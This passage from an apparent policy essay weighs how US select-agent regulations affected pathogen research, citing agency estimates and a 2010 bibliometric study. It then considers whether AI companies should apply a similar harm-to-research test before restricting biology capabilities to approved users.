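This evidence is suggestive but weak. The department doesn't compare Valley fever with a similar disease that stayed on the list. It says climate change is contributing to Valley fever in California, which could have attracted researchers anyway. The department also says very few laboratories had the resources for Brucella research, although 112 entities were registered to hold the bacteria, perhaps many of them mainly for diagnostic tests.

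The CDC estimated that the change would bring the government a one-time net saving of only about $8,800. That estimate couldn't include the vaccines that nobody had developed or the students who had chosen another subject, and those losses are likely to be greater.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, Dias and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the effect of these laws on a whole field. They examined papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws, and used Klebsiella pneumoniae, a bacterium that isn't a select agent, for comparison.

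The field grew after 2002, with more scientists, more papers and more collaboration between organisations. But authors came and went faster than in research on the comparison bacterium, and each paper took about two to five times as much American funding as before.

The rules probably don't explain all of that increase. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters, and money for new laboratories or vaccine development can take years to produce papers, if it ever does. The study also covers the first years of the system, when laboratories were still learning to comply.

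Most of these costs come from rules on buildings, inventories, shipping and inspections, which an AI company wouldn't need to copy. An AI requirement would therefore add little expense for people who already have an approval. It would shut out everyone else, because they have no practical way to get one.

Since 2018, Congress has required the Department of Agriculture to consider whether listing an agent would harm research on the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. An AI company could apply the same test before requiring security risk assessment approval for any particular capability. It would also have to consider that excluded biologists may switch to models they can download and use without safeguards.
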